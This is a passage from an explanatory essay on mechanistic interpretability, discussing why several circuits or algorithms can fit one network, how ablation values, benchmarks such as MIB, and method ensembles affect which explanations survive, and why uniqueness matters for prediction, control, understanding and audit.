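The first algorithm checks whether a and b differ. The second outputs 1 if at least one bit is on but not both. Both match the network on all four inputs, so only swapping internal values could distinguish them.

Suppose we copy "both are on" from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The second algorithm now has "yes, yes" and outputs 0. In the network, "yes, yes" means h = 3, which also gives 0. Some swaps produce "no, yes", which corresponds to none of the four inputs. The algorithm outputs 0 for "no, yes", so we can assign that combination an unused value such as h = 4, for which the network also outputs 0. The second algorithm then matches the network's output after every swap. The first does too, because each combination of a and b has its own value of h. Both have a perfect IIA, as did several alignments in an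 earlier exhaustive search of small XOR networks.

The construction requires the layer to produce different activations for inputs that the algorithm treats differently, since no translation can recover lost information. The later layers must also be able to produce every output the algorithm requires, if necessary from activations that no real input causes. Neither condition requires the network to have learned the algorithm. Random weights can keep the inputs distinct, and a flexible translation can then perform the missing computation.

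One response is to require the translation to give each variable a separate direction. Both algorithms then fail in this example, because a single number has only one direction. But this requirement assumes that networks store information along straight lines, and the swaps alone can't justify that assumption. The requirement also doesn't prevent every false match, since the patch that combined H1 and H2 used a straight direction.

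Before this argument appeared, Wu and colleagues had accepted that one network can match more than one algorithm. They claim only that an algorithm with 100% IIA faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Méloux and colleagues still consider this approach promising, because a coarser description can treat several redundant routes as one variable, but they say that current measures don't identify a unique explanation.

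### Does it help to refute explanations?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think interpretability research has become good at rejecting explanations without producing useful ones, and they list both saliency maps and circuits among its disappointments. Against saliency maps, they cite the finding that the maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of a model. Adebayo and colleagues found this for Guided Backprop but not for the plain gradient, so it doesn't count against saliency maps in general.

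Hendrycks and Hiscott's example for circuits comes from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform one task, but the group did worse when they slightly changed the format of the questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott reasonably take this as a sign that the explanation was partial and the method too slow. The result also shows the advantage of a claim that covers many prompts, which is that researchers can test it on new prompts and find it wrong. A saliency map explains only one prediction, so results from a new question format could not have contradicted it.

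They also doubt that a paragraph could describe the behaviour of a modern model, whose weights take up terabytes, because the model itself could then have been far smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a circuit is meant to explain only one behaviour. Their point that short explanations leave out rare cases, where the risks often lie, is harder to answer. The hand-built IOI circuit, for example, missed most of GPT-2's mistakes.

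Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control a model's behaviour. Whether a change works through a dormant pathway may not matter for control, but it matters for explanation, because shifting a model's activity along some direction can change its behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Defenders of causal abstraction, which matches networks with algorithms, agree that single neurons are often the wrong unit of analysis. Wu and colleagues describe a small network, trained on an equality problem, that carried out a simple symbolic algorithm exactly, but only in patterns spread over many neurons. They argue that standard patching will miss such structure because it assumes that each neuron has its own role. A researcher who patched that network one neuron at a time could have wrongly concluded that it did not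 use the algorithm.

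## Can the remaining choices be settled, and does a unique explanation matter?

Internal interventions can refute some explanations, but which explanations survive still depends on the replacement value, the metric and the prompts. Researchers have tried to justify these choices, standardise them and make them matter less. The small network that outputs min(a + b, 1) is a useful check on each proposal. Its components A and B both copy the input bit x, and under zero ablation either one alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so {A} and {B} tie.

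### Justifying the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, begin by asking how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. An ablation can lower performance in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that later components need. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put it into a state that never arose in training. Only deletion shows how much the component matters, so Li and Janson choose the replacement that keeps spoofing to a minimum. This is the constant c that minimises

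average over inputs x of L(output with the component set to c, normal output),

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No formula gives this constant for a real network, so they find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean.

In the small network, we can ablate B and average the squared error over x = 0 and x = 1:

| Replacement for B | Average squared error |
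|---|---|
| Its value on a random input (0 or 1) | ¼ |
| Its mean, ½ | ⅛ |
| The best constant, 0 | 0 |

Component A still carries all the information the output needs, so the errors in the first two rows come entirely from spoofing. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower error than the best constant, because a random replacement's error is an average of the errors for individual constants. Here, resampling averages an error of ½ for the constant 1 and an error of 0 for the constant 0.

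Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP block, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage measured with the older methods came from spoofing.

Li and Janson also searched for circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit's loss was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation. This is weak evidence for optimal ablation, because the method chooses its constants to make the loss low. A comparison with the hand-built IOI circuit is more informative. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower. A hand-built circuit should do fairly well if it captures the mechanism, so Li and Janson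 count the smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation. But that assumes the hand-built circuit is right, and Shi and colleagues found that about a fifth of its edges were unnecessary.

Optimal ablation determines the replacement value only after someone has chosen L and the prompts. If we test the small network only on x = 1, setting both components to 1 doesn't increase the loss, so even the empty circuit passes. The method also doesn't break the tie between {A} and {B}, because the best constant is zero for either component.

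For saliency maps, a user can justify a baseline by matching it to the question. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her when it accepted others needs a baseline of accepted applicants. A bank that asks why her score is below average needs the average applicant as the baseline. Axioms can then determine each feature's attribution, but the maps for the two questions may still differ, and someone has to decide which accepted applicants make a fair comparison.

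### Fixing the settings for everyone

A field can also agree on common settings without proving they are the best. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) propose a benchmark for this purpose. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has fixed partner prompts, and the benchmark replaces ablated activations with their values on a partner. Mueller and colleagues fix the pairs because they think the partner prompt largely defines the task. They score submissions on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects absent from the public data.

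They could not reduce faithfulness to one number. Some researchers want to find the parts that help a model with a task, while others want every part that affects its answer, including those that make it worse. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims valid, so they use two scores. Let f(k) be the normalised faithfulness of a method's circuit when it keeps a share k of the edges. Then

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

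A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, while the best CMD (circuit–model distance) is zero. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may outperform the full network, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD.

Integrating over all sizes removes the need to pick a cut-off, but it gives some sizes much more weight than others. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. The sizes up to 1% then have about 1.4% of the total weight, while the full network, where f is always 1, has a quarter. A method whose circuits failed completely at every measured size up to 1% and were perfect at every larger one would have a CMD of about 0.014, which is better than any method in the original paper achieved for IOI in GPT-2 small. The IOI circuit found with Edge Pruning has about 260 edges, or 0.8% of the total, so the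 benchmark gives little weight to circuits of the size that researchers would most like to interpret.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit to perform IOI. For that model, the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a method scores a true edge above a false one.

| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
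| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, partner-prompt values | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, means | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The version of EAP-IG that follows a path between inputs did best on average across the benchmark. For attribution patching in GPT-2 small, using means or optimal constants instead of partner-prompt values made the CMD about ten times worse. Mueller and colleagues had expected partner-prompt values to do better, because the benchmark also uses them to evaluate circuits. On the known circuit, however, means and optimal constants did slightly better. Results from one small model aren't enough to tell which replacement is best, but a good CMD partly reflects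 a match with the benchmark's settings.

Exact patching had the lowest CMD in GPT-2 small but did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, and that the effect of removing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together.

A second track tests whether a network uses the variables of a proposed algorithm. DAS, which learns a direction for patching, generally did best. On science questions, it reached an IIA of 88% in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B at its best layer for the variable representing the answer's position. For the "carry the one" variable in addition problems, it reached only 35% and 65%. The benchmark can therefore provide evidence against an algorithm that seems natural to people, but someone still has to propose the algorithms.

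### Demanding that an explanation cover more

A stricter test might leave fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues, who counted 85 circuits for XOR in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, doubt that simplicity is enough to decide between them. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks.

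They see more promise in the full version of causal abstraction. It requires an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Tests based on IIA don't fully enforce these requirements.

In the small network, {A} fails the stricter requirement. If x = 0 and we set B to 1, the output changes from 0 to 1, so an account of A alone omits something that affects the output. {B} fails for the same reason. The account "the output is 1 if A or B is on" covers all four combinations and explains why each component was enough alone. Here the stricter criterion does more than any choice of replacement value, because it replaces two competing explanations with one that includes both.

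In a large network, almost every component may affect the output a little, so a complete explanation could be nearly as large as the network. Researchers would then need another threshold to decide which effects are small enough to ignore. They would also have to restrict how activations translate into the algorithm's variables, since without restrictions the network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

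*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) strengthens the test differently, by proving that a circuit works across continuous ranges of inputs and replacement activations. It uses neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network has some property throughout a region of inputs. In the small network, the error of {A} equals c, the value that replaces B's output. If c can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the error cannot exceed 0.1, which a finite sample of replacements could not prove by itself.

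The framework can also guarantee that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, using a property called circuit monotonicity. A test is monotone, in the usual sense, if adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. If a circuit passes such a test but fails when it loses any single part, it must also fail when it loses any group of parts. Otherwise, we could put back all but one of the group's parts and the circuit would still pass, so the part left out would be unnecessary.

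The paper reports much stronger guarantees than sampling-based methods provide. But each guarantee applies only to the ranges someone has specified, and {A} and {B} would receive identical guarantees, since neither contains an unnecessary part. Monotonicity may also fail in real networks, because adding a head that lowers the correct name's score can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Combining several explanations

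If repeated searches return different circuits, a researcher can keep only the edges found in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the copying task, and accuracy rose by about five percentage points. This suggests that much of the variation between runs was noise.

A vote works less well when the network has several separate routes that are each sufficient. Suppose there are three such routes and each search returns one at random. Over many runs, each route appears about a third of the time, so a majority vote keeps none of them. Keeping every edge from every run would preserve all three routes, but also the noise. The cut-off for keeping an edge therefore matters. In the copying study, edges found in at least three of the five conditions worked far better than those found in all five.

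Researchers can also combine different methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes eight methods that three teams submitted to MIB's circuit track. One team averaged the edge scores from three versions of attribution patching and from Edge Pruning, which it initialized with attribution scores to save time. In the team's tests, the mean worked better than a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the team reports that its combination had the lowest CMD and highest CPR on both the public and private leaderboards, but cautions that the result may not hold for other benchmarks or architectures.

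The success of the average suggests that some of the methods' errors cancel out. This makes sense for circuit methods that estimate the same effect, but saliency methods often measure different quantities. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, cite earlier work in which combining saliency scores improved measures such as stability. A stable average can still be hard to interpret. For min(a + b, 1) at a = b = 1, with a zero baseline, three methods gave each input 0 and two gave each ½. The average of all five is ⅕, which matches neither the effect of removing one input (0) nor the effect of removing both (1). The average would also change if the analyst added another method of either kind.

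A more cautious approach is to report only the comparisons that all the methods agree on. For the review of *Rashomon*, the combined explanation would rank "great" first and leave the other words unranked.

### Training a network so that methods agree

A developer can train a network so that saliency methods disagree less, instead of combining their conflicting maps. Jukić and colleagues suspected that the methods disagree partly because a text classifier's internal state for one word also contains information about the rest of the sentence. They added one of two penalties to the training loss to keep these states distinct. The first, tying, is the average squared distance between each word's internal state and its original embedding (the vector that represents the word at the input). The second, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between the states and their mean, which is high when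 the states all point in similar directions.

The table gives the average Pearson correlation between pairs of saliency methods, as a range over four datasets.

| Model | Ordinary training | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| DistilBERT | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 | 0.51 to 0.60 |

Tying raised agreement on every dataset. Conicity had mixed results and lowered the LSTM's agreement on long film reviews from 0.72 to 0.64. Neither penalty reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by more than three points on the test data. A loss this small was likely because the researchers had chosen the strongest penalty that kept the loss within three points on separate validation data.

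Schwarzschild and colleagues made agreement itself part of the training loss:

(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · disagreement.

The disagreement term falls as the Pearson and Spearman correlations between two saliency maps rise, and λ sets its weight in the training loss. The researchers trained small networks on three tabular datasets to make the plain gradient agree with integrated gradients. With λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ordered the same way rose from 87% to 96% on new examples from a housing dataset. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training loss did not include, the share rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity-price data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

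A network can make the two gradients match by becoming more linear, and the trained networks did become more linear. But this can't fully explain the improved agreement, because ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, also made networks more linear and hardly improved agreement. This fits the earlier example of 3x₁ + x₂, where two methods rank the features differently even though the function is linear.

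#### Does agreement show accuracy?

The methods might have agreed because training made their maps uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with prediction. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these features in its top five for 11.8% of examples after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement, compared with over 98% for random rankings. The maps therefore still separated useful features from useless ones, but the test can't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

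Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that treating agreement as evidence of accuracy assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. The assumption can fail even for min(a + b, 1), where three methods all gave scores of zero to the two inputs that produced the entire output.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when developers have trained for it. Two independent methods that agree may both have detected something real, but if the network was trained to make them agree, they will do so whether or not they have. This training also changes the network, so it can't resolve a dispute about a model already in use. Its best justification is practical, since the user's choice of method matters less if a slightly less accurate network gives similar maps under several methods.

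### Does it matter if several explanations survive?

Even strict criteria may leave more than one explanation. When Méloux and colleagues varied the size of their small networks, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping onto an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. They call two explanations incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but involve different algorithms or locations, so explanations that answer different questions can coexist.

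One response is to stop requiring uniqueness and judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues think this pragmatic view resolves the dispute over dormant pathways, because a direction found by DAS can be useful even if the network doesn't normally use it.

They also compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness s, at position q with velocity v. The Lagrangian formulation works with position and velocity and starts from kinetic minus potential energy, ½mv² − ½sq². The Hamiltonian formulation works with position and momentum p = mv and starts from their sum, p²/2m + ½sq². Each has its own rules for deriving the motion, and both lead to

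m × acceleration = −sq.

Physicists use both. The two describe the system in different terms, but no measurement of the spring could favour one over the other. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several theories equally well.

The comparison offers only limited reassurance about circuits. The two formulations also make the same predictions about changes to the mass or the spring, whereas {A} and {B} behave alike only while the rest of the network is off. If {A} explains the intact network, removing A should destroy the behaviour; if {B} does, removing A should make no difference. That experiment can therefore distinguish them. The analogy fits better when two explanations make the same prediction for every intervention a researcher could perform. Until researchers have tried more interventions, a tie may only mean that the test was too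 narrow.

### Prediction, control, understanding and audit

Someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour doesn't need a unique explanation. Two circuits with different edges are equally useful if both correctly predict what the model does on the inputs that matter. The user still needs to test them on new inputs, including ones where the model makes mistakes, because a circuit can match a model's average performance and still fail to predict most of its errors.

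*Control* also doesn't require uniqueness, but it may require completeness. One intervention can be enough to make a model produce a particular answer, if it works reliably and without unwanted side effects. Removing a behaviour is harder, because the developer has to find every route that could produce it, including backups. If a developer disabled A because {A} had passed a faithfulness test, the small network would work exactly as before.

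The case for uniqueness is stronger when the aim is understanding. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer a single coherent account and find incompatible ones unsatisfying. But that preference isn't evidence that a network has only one mechanism. Understanding the network requires knowing how the surviving accounts fit together, for example that either component is enough, and which routes operate in an ordinary run.

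The pragmatic view isn't enough for an auditor, who needs analysts to reach compatible conclusions about the claim under review, even if their saliency maps or circuits differ. Suppose a bank's analyst reports that a bankruptcy counted against a loan applicant, and the regulator's analyst reports that it counted in her favour. Each method may be useful to the person who chose it, but the regulator can't base a decision on both reports, and the bank could choose whichever one suits it.

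Mahale's rule, which accepts a claim only if enough defensible specifications support it, addresses this need. A regulator could also fix the baseline or ablation, the metric and the test data before anyone sees the results. That would stop a company from choosing its settings afterwards, but it would make every analyst repeat any error built into the protocol. An auditor therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the protocol. For the loan, the simplest is to remove the bankruptcy from the application, rerun the model and see which way the score moves.
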